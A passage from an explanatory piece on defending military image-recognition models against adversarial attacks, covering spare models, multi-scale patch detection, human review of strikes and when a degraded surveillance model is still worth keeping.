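Zhang and colleagues tested a defence in which an army divides its training data, trains a separate model on each part and keeps all but one in reserve. If an enemy steals the model in use, the army replaces it with a spare. These models were weaker because each had less training data. Under the same black-box attack, a model trained on all the pictures was 18% accurate, while models trained on a third of them were 10–12% accurate. Zhang and colleagues think the method may be advisable only when a white-box attack is very likely.

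They also suggest running detectors at several image scales, because a patch that works at one scale is unlikely to work at all of them. This defence could be set up before an attack, and a human can review the image if the detector's answers differ between scales. Another defence, which shuffled the pixels in a way the attacker would struggle to copy, made attacks much less effective but reduced the model's accuracy on the small test pictures by 20%.

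Stricter human review is the natural response to decoys, since reviewers can require data from a second sensor or a longer look before they approve a strike. Spot-checking frames in which the model found nothing, or lowering its reporting threshold, would help more with missed trucks, but both would give the same reviewers more work.

Withdrawing the model is sometimes right, and in the wartime analogy, withdrawing it quickly is an advantage in itself. A weapon that has begun to confuse civilian and military vehicles should lose its automatic targeting at once, even if a repair is only days away. But a surveillance model that now finds 40% of trucks instead of 90% can still be useful, because it finds some trucks that people would not have time to look for.

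People may not be able to replace such a model. Ukraine's defence ministry says its system processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. If each lasted an hour, watching them all would take about 625 people working 160 hours a month, so a unit that switched off the software would have to leave most of the video unwatched.
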